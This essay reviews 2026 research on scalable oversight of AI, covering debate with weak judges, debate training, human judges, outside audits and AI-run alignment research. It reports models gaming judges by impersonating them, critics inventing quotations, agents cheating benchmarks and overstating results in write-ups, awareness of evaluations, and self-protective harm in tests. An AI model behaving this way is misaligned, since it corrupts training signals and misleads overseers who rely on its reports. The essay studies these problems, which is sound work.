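In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In one condition, only the solver argued, defending its answer. In the other, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solver. The gains below use a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

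| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic | Judge checked the answer itself, without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

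The last two columns cover a sample of correct verdicts. The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance. A simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points.

All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them. They solved 60 to 74% of the problems but judged 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a working program. Even so, the models did find evaluating easier than generating, but in two of the five pairings this did not help the judge.

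The weak judge gained from a critic when the critic judged solutions better than the judge did alone and the judge then checked the critic's points. The two judges that gained nothing mostly summarised what the critic had told them. There were only five pairings, so this pattern is plausible but not established. It resembles the index fund experiment, in which many people received the right fee figures and didn't act on them.

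Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is the improvement that Leike's rule of discarding unproven work depends on. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds added no measurable improvement. A single independent review may therefore be enough, at least for judging finished work.

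### Debate as a training method

A critic that helps with finished work may help less once models train against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems using only verdicts from a weaker AI judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them, so they could see when the model began exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

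Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge into its solutions. About 90% of the solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point improvement is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

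The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrain it. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply in a third turn partly made up for this.

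In a separate experiment, the model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge which were right. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Mathematics also suits debate, because a calculation can settle a dispute over whether a step is wrong. Nobody has shown that debate training works as well for research plans or safety arguments.

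### People as judges

People are less consistent than a frozen AI judge, but they may learn more from a debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

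Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges who heard from one adviser, which argued for the wrong claim half the time, fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate seems to correct some false beliefs, but more than two in five judges were still wrong afterward. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance in groups of about 100 people.

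According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in earlier experiments did better with debate than with one adviser partly because advisers assigned the wrong answer obscured the evidence. Those advisers were unusually bad, since ordinary assistants are not ordered to argue for falsehoods half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser defend its own answer, so their comparison is fairer.

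AI judges gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. When the researchers did not assign any beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. A judge can apparently be too weak for debate to help, and hearing the arguments may even make it less accurate.

Panels of judges helped only under some conditions. When the researchers combined human verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They also formed panels of seven AI judges with opposing assigned beliefs and let them discuss the case. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave in nearly twice as often as judges in a mistaken minority (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, correct minorities gave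 in less often than mistaken ones (11.1% against 27.8%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Several opinions from the same model may therefore add little to a single opinion.

### Market aids and their counterparts

Like shoppers, the people who supervise AI rarely judge without help. Most of the aids that make up for shoppers' poor judgment have a rough counterpart in AI oversight.

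| In consumer markets | In AI oversight | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Critic models | The critic may share the blind spots of the model it reviews |
| Brands and track records | A model's or developer's past behaviour | New models arrive before a reputation can form |
| Laboratory tests and benchmarks | Safety evaluations | Models may recognise the test |
| Returns | Rollback to an earlier model | Some harm happens before anyone notices, or cannot be undone |
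| Regulators | Outside audits | Auditors often depend on the developer's own evidence |

A laboratory that tests air conditioners did not design them, so it has no particular reason to overlook the designer's mistakes. A critic model, however, may be a copy of the model whose work it reviews, or may have learned from much the same data, so it may share that model's blind spots. Under a rule in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a user accepts an answer only after it passes several checks, each with a limited chance of missing a false claim. If each check misses 20% of false claims and the checks fail independently, five checks together miss about 0.03%. But if 5% of false claims fall in a blind spot that all the checks share, at least 5% get through no matter how many checks people add.

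A reader made a similar argument in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, a post that Leike, now at Anthropic, published in January 2026. The reader argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this could break down if one model, or several closely related models, did most of the research. Using critic models from several developers would help, although those models also learn from overlapping data.

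Reputation is a weak safeguard because models change quickly. A product's reputation can take years to reflect its quality, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 within about six months of 2025. A developer's record can build up over a longer period, but a good record on tasks that people can check is only indirect evidence about tasks they can't. A deceptive model would also have a reason to behave well until it had earned trust.

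Safety evaluations have the same weakness as emissions tests if a model can detect that it is being tested. But developers can inspect a model's internals, as Contag and colleagues did with engine software. According to Leike, Anthropic found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of evaluations, and the final model was less aware and better behaved. Leike guesses that this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in test results. Car buyers had no comparable access, and most AI users don't either.

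Rollback worked well when ChatGPT became too flattering. It would not help if a model had already leaked private data or copied itself to computers outside the developer's control. Flawed research may be the hardest case, because people may not know which result was wrong, and if they have used it to train the next model, restoring the old model doesn't correct the new one.

Outside auditors can catch what a developer misses or plays down. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from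 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review shows the value of letting an auditor see unpublished evidence, because someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. But METR was judging evidence that Anthropic had gathered, much as Australia's regulator relied on sunscreen tests that manufacturers had commissioned. CHOICE could buy the sunscreens and test them itself. Outside auditors can also buy access to a released model, but not to the internal systems where a developer uses it for research.

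### Research that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how good checking can be. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At one line per second, a person would need about 590 eight-hour days to read the proof.

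This is strong evidence for both the cost claim and the reliability claim. People only had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking software was sound. They didn't have to trust Claude, understand how it found the proof or follow each step. Leike had suggested a theorem-proving system in 2022 as an example of AI that could safely help with alignment research. However, nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a statement that Lean could check. Researchers can prove useful facts about programs, but someone still has to judge whether those facts make a system safe.

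Benchmarks provide a looser kind of automatic check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten measurable problems, including sycophancy, deception and readiness to follow harmful requests. The agents invented training methods, tried them on small models and saw the scores. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

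These methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues treat it more as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and agents searching for methods, than as a direct contest.

The researchers also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a low rate that excludes any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or hid a step that broke the rules.

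### Research that people have to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions with no fixed score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for NeurIPS, the conference in Leike's example, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

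These reviewers were confident and gave specific reasons, so the study is decent evidence that experts can recognise poor AI research. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions. If good evaluation requires having done the research already, it saves little work. Ordinary peer review takes less work but is less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues report that, in the NeurIPS experiments, a second set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, which makes the 77% agreement that impressed Leike look weaker.

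AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviews also buried the most serious faults among minor ones. An outside tool was more lenient about early drafts, and the agents gave its approval too much weight in their final reports.

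A model's confident write-up can be a poor guide to what it achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could measure the gap because it had the human method for comparison. A supervisor with only the write-up would have had to rerun the experiments to check the results.

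### Leike's position in 2026

Leike has become more optimistic since 2022. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic's models improved greatly during 2025 in automated audits, where one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. One serious problem, models harming people in tests to protect themselves or their goals, fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

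But Leike also describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on tasks that are hard and lack a clear measure of success, despite working on them for much of 2025. The best guess at the reason was that extra reasoning did not help with the examples for which the company had reliable answers. The lack of progress matters because scalable oversight would be most useful for these tasks.

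Leike responds that automated alignment research can avoid many of them. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including scalable oversight, and could write detailed scoring rules for others. Models that lack research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. Leike also expects alignment researchers to be able to follow the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher, because it is in their own field.

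Chen and colleagues' results support the part of this argument about measurable problems. Kirgis and colleagues' results are harder to fit with the argument, since their agents lacked the judgment to tell when they had answered a question. Repeating an experiment catches lucky results but cannot show that the experiment measured the right thing. The plan is most convincing for research in which people already agree on what counts as success.

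### Which claim each design needs

The claim that evaluating takes less effort than generating is enough on its own when a mistake does little harm and a later test will catch it. If an AI system suggests 200 experiments, a researcher can skim the list, run the ten that look best and lose little by misjudging some of them. Much of the speed that Leike hopes for could come from this kind of sorting.

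If people train an AI on a judgment or act on it without checking it further, the judgment also has to be reliable. The kind of reliability required varies between oversight designs.

| Design | Reliability it needs |
|---|---|
| Direct human rating | Raters are right more often than wrong on every kind of question |
| Recursive reward modelling | People can judge each assistant's help, and errors do not build up between levels |
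| Debate | Honest arguments usually beat dishonest ones in front of the judge |
| Automated research with an exact check | People have chosen the right thing to check |
| Other automated research | People rarely accept flawed work that matters |

Debate requires the least knowledge from the judge, who can start out ignorant or even mistaken. But Kenton and colleagues' critic won by writing at length, so the judge also has to resist persuasion. Wentworth's objection about properties that people cannot check applies most directly to the last row.

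People can also have good reason to delegate work they can't verify well. Many patients are right to have surgery they can't evaluate, because they have evidence about the surgeon and would be worse off untreated. *Alignment is not solved* describes a similar goal, a model that researchers trust more than themselves to do alignment research well. On this view, people need good evidence about the model's character and competence, and they can accept some work they can't fully check.

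How much evidence they need depends on what a mistake would cost. If good work is worth *G*, bad work does damage *L* and the alternative is to do nothing, delegating pays on average when the chance of good work is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If bad work would do as much damage as good work would do good, accepting the work is worthwhile when it is more likely to be good than bad. If the damage would be 999 times as large as the benefit, the work has to be more than 99.9% likely to be good. Shoppers are usually closer to the first case, because they can replace a bad phone.

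It is often wrong to compare delegating to a model with doing nothing, because human researchers make mistakes too, and other developers may build more powerful systems in the meantime. This can justify delegating with less confidence, but it doesn't establish how much confidence is warranted. The evidence about a model's character comes largely from audits that other models help to run and judge. METR thought the risk was low mainly because models had limited capabilities, which will be less reassuring as models improve.
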